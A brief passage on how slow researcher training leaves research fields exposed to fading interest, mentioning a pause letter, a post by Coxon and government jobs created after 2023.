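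Research is especially vulnerable to a decline in interest because researchers take so long to train. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 because of Coxon's post may finish in 2032. By then the student will need a supervisor who stayed in the field and an employer with a permanent budget. The pause letter provided neither, but some of the government jobs created after 2023 still exist.
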